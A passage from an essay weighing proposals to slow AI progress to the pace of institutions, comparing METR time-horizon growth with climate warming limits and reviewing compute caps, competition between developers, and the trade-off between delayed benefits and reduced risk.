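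Another approach is to start from damage, as the WBGU did. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, does this using the Epoch index. The worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, cost about $700 billion. The most damaging AI attack so far was arguably the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion, when the best public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles each time the time horizon doubles, which happens every five points. Chernobyl's damage is about seven or eight doublings above the theft's, which would put an AI disaster as costly as Chernobyl at a score of 203 to 208.

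At the present pace, seven or eight doublings would take just over two years. ptd calls the assumption about danger heavily simplified and inaccurate, and uses the result to propose a threshold at which companies should devote a quarter of their computing power to safety. The proposal does not limit speed. Like the WBGU's calculation, this one is weak because it depends mostly on a guess about damage, and for AI there are hardly any studies of damage to adjust.

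### What governments could limit

Governments cannot directly set how fast time horizons grow, any more than they can set the temperature. Larsen and Dean point out that any real slowdown must either reduce the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and labour, or make developers use them less efficiently.

Suppose a government wanted time horizons to grow by 59 per cent a year. They would have to double every 18 months instead of every 3.6, which means 80 per cent fewer doublings a year. If the number of doublings were proportional to the computing power spent on capabilities research, a company that now devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to such research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would have to cut that share to about 13 per cent. For growth of 26 per cent a year, it would have to cut the share to about 6 per cent.

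Warming is roughly proportional to total carbon emissions, but no one has shown that the relationship is proportional for AI. Researchers with fewer chips might choose their experiments more carefully, which would weaken the cap's effect. A cap could also slow progress more than expected if it prevented experiments that later work depended on.

Deciding what to count is also hard. Larsen and Dean admit they can't crisply define capabilities research, since work on safety can also make models more capable. Limiting only part of the process moves effort elsewhere. If governments limited pretraining, companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the wait to develop better training methods, as Lorica notes from Anthropic's discussion. Cutting methane instead of carbon dioxide is a similar substitution, but climate scientists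 can calculate the warming from each gas.

AI growth is easier to control than warming in one respect. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions takes decades to slow warming noticeably, whereas cutting computing power would delay the next training run within months. Companies would still have the models they had already trained, so the public could still see rapid progress for a while after research slowed.

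### Units and exponential growth

The gap between 1 and 2°C is the same size as the gap between 2 and 3°C. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like these. On METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is measured in minutes, this single upgrade added more than all earlier AI research combined, which few people would accept. The same increase amounts to 1.3 doublings of the time horizon.

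Doublings may also be unequal, though they look more sensible. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A limit of one doubling per rule would be stricter in some parts of the range than in others.

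Lewis also questions whether AI itself is improving exponentially. The time people need for a task may rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them. In that case, a model that improved by equal steps would appear to improve exponentially when measured in human time. In METR's original results, each extra 6 percentage points on the whole set of tasks corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. A plot of the raw score over time is close to a straight line, with a bend in 2024 that might come from how METR combined easy and hard tasks.

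With steady exponential growth, a rule that takes three years to come into force is always ten doublings behind. That lag is large but constant, so there is no critical rate when it is measured in doublings. Measured in hours, the lag grows without limit. A rule written for 27-hour models would be about 27,600 hours behind when it came into force, and a rule begun then would be more than 28 million hours behind. Nobody knows whether danger grows with the time horizon or with its logarithm, so it is unclear which measure is right. If doublings also keep getting faster, the lag grows on either scale.

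Temperature is an imperfect measure of harm too, because a degree of global warming affects a mountain frog and a wheat farmer very differently. But people who disagree about the effects of warming still agree, to within a few tenths of a degree, on how much the world has warmed.

Exponential growth also makes a limit on speed less protective over time. Warming of 0.1°C per decade adds 1°C in a century, whereas time horizons that grew by 26 per cent a year would still increase a thousandfold in thirty years. The slower pace would give institutions ten rule-making cycles instead of one before models reached the same point, but models would eventually reach it at any growth rate above zero. A government worried about a particular capability would also need to limit the level of that capability.

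### Institutions that can change their own speed

Unlike a beech, which cannot choose to seed at a younger age, a legislature can change how it makes rules. It can pass a broad law once and let an agency adjust the details. If the agency adjusted its limits every three months, as SB 27 would require in California, time horizons would double 0.8 times between adjustments at the present pace. If the agency could tolerate one full doubling between adjustments, it could permit time horizons to grow sixteenfold a year, which is faster than they grow today. On this reasoning, speeding up institutions could substitute for slowing AI.

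But changing a number every quarter is only useful if someone knows what to change it to. The agency needs staff, tests and information from companies, and companies need time to comply. Leicht doubts that even quarterly reports will be frequent enough in 2027. Some delays are also deliberate. Public consultation, parliamentary debate and court appeals take time, but a rule made without them may be worse or have less public support.

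Institutions could also use AI to help draft rules, read companies' reports and test other models. If this cut the time needed to make a large law from three years to one, the tolerable number of doublings a year would triple. The help would probably be uneven, because METR's results suggest that models are better at tasks with checkable answers than at judging what a new rule should achieve. An agency that relied on AI to supervise AI would also need a way to know whether its own models were trustworthy.

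The record of past laws has the same limitation as the pollen record. It shows how fast legislatures have moved, but they may be able to move much faster. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed its Coronavirus Act within six days of the bill's introduction. An AI emergency might produce a law as quickly, but probably a crude one. Leicht expects that politicians who become alarmed before anyone has designed a better method will shut down a company or two, or ban new models. Larsen and Dean hope to avoid this by having companies build and test a system now for reporting their use of computing power, so that a later law would be quicker to write.

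### Competition between developers

A country that breaks an emissions limit gains cheaper energy and shares the resulting warming with everyone else. A developer that breaks a limit on AI progress may gain a lasting lead over those that obey, so the temptation is stronger. A few rule-breakers could also do more to undermine the AI limit, because one company can reach a dangerous capability alone, while no single power station can warm the world by 2°C.

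Forethought's proposed speed limit therefore includes an exception that lets a developer go faster if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This is reasonable for one careful company among reckless ones. But rival companies seldom agree on which of them is the careful one, and if each invoked the exception, the limit would no longer constrain any of them. An outside party would have to judge whether a competitor is demonstrably less cautious.

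Amodei's proposed first step is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which his company has accepted. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on limits, though he notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. The third step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they could be shown to comply.

The usual objection is that China would catch up in the meantime. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to copy and fewer algorithms to steal. If so, a limit in the United States alone would help China catch up less than the objection assumes, but the slowing effect on Chinese companies weakens as they do more of their own research.

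### Who wants to pace AI, and to what

People who want AI to slow to the speed of institutions do not all have the same speed in mind. Leicht wants governments to be able to slow AI when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions, and to let it go faster when they are comfortable. He would combine limits on inputs, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress itself. He also thinks pacing could appeal to people who dislike regulation, since it might prevent a much harsher crackdown later. Part of Amodei's argument is that society should have a democratic say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

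Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, has a much milder limit in mind. In a comment reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he describes a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". In the worked example, that would allow more than ten doublings during a three-year rule. He evidently wants to prevent a runaway acceleration, not to make AI wait for legislatures. The word "pacing" therefore covers limits that differ by a factor of ten or more.

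The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow adoption already limits the pace of change. In their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around it. On this view, a time horizon is the wrong measure of change for institutions, which have to adapt to what people do with AI rather than to what a model can do in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than limit the technology.

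This is a good answer to some of the fears about jobs and public services. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a new kind of AI, regulators have that long to monitor its adoption. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. A few criminals can use a new model for cyberattacks on the day it appears, and AI companies quickly use their own models for research, where METR found progress running at about twice its earlier pace. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. If they continue to fall short, slow adoption will protect society for longer.

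Others would tie each advance to proof that safety has kept up, instead of setting a speed limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Nobody would need to estimate how long adaptation takes, because companies would wait for it. But someone would still have to decide how much lag is tolerable when defining "well enough". Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in basing limits on loss, which a pacing regime would have to make up for.

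Lifland favours a pause, so his tolerable rate is currently zero. If talks on an international slowdown failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to restart, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. In the WBGU's window, the permitted rate of warming likewise fell to zero at the ceiling. But the council could specify its ceiling, while nobody can yet say at which capability AI becomes too dangerous to develop further.

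All of these proposals delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei, who favours slowing down, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI could eventually prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, but only after ten more doublings. Those doublings would take three years at the present pace and thirty under a strict limit of 26 per cent a year. During the extra 27 years, about 16 million people would die whom AI could have saved.

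That is 0.2 per cent of the world's population. A slowdown would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.2 percentage points. This threshold rises in proportion to the benefits, so it would be 4 percentage points if AI could prevent one death in five. The calculation leaves out the catastrophe's effect on future generations and any good that present models can do during the slowdown. It shows why people who agree that slowing down is worthwhile can disagree about how much to slow down, since there is no reliable estimate of either the benefits or the reduction in risk.

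Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes another drawback of restraint: it could delay safe superintelligence, which might help civilisation survive other dangers. It still finds a strong case for an ideal form of restraint, and especially for "building the brakes", so that governments and companies could slow down if stronger evidence showed that they had to. The harder questions are about how restraint would work in practice. Brakes would be useful whatever the tolerable rate is, so governments could start building them before anyone has settled on a number.
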